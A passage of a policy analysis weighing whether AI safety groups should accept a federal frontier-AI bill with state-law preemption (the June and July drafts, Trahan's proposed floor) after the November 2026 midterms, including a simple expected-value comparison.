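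Allies also assign different values. A group that works on hiring discrimination might give the June draft a negative value, because the draft offered it no new protection and threatened some existing laws. Broad preemption makes this conflict worse, while one-to-one preemption mostly avoids it.

### Did prospects worsen after the midterms?

Leicht predicted that frontier policy would be less likely to succeed after the November 2026 elections, because politicians would have found more popular ways to campaign on AI. He also doubted that Democratic gains would help, since a partisan bill would be unlikely to pass the Senate and become law.

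The terms offered to safety groups have improved so far. In the autumn of 2025, Ball was offering little more than SB 53. By July 2026, a bipartisan bill included outside verification and emergency orders, which went well beyond the minimum Leicht had suggested, and its preemption was much narrower than he had thought necessary. Sixteen days after the November election, Trahan proposed a floor that would let states keep stricter frontier laws. Sponsors of the frontier bill drew some of their best arguments from Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, although Leicht had doubted that "warning shots" would help the cause.

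However, the floor is only an outline. Obernolte had not agreed to it, and the trade association TechNet had responded even to the July bill by praising the broader June proposal as "a constructive starting point". The offer is now better for safety groups but perhaps less likely to pass. Leicht has been wrong about the terms so far, but his doubt about partisan bills still applies, because this one would need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

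If Obernolte gets the July version to a vote before January, safety groups will have to decide whether to accept a ceiling now or hold out for a floor they might never get. A group that valued the July bill at 4 in the example should accept it only if the group thinks the floor has less than a one-in-five chance. That is a reasonable estimate, given who would have to vote for the floor and sign it. But the group should first insist that state laws stay in force until the federal duties begin.
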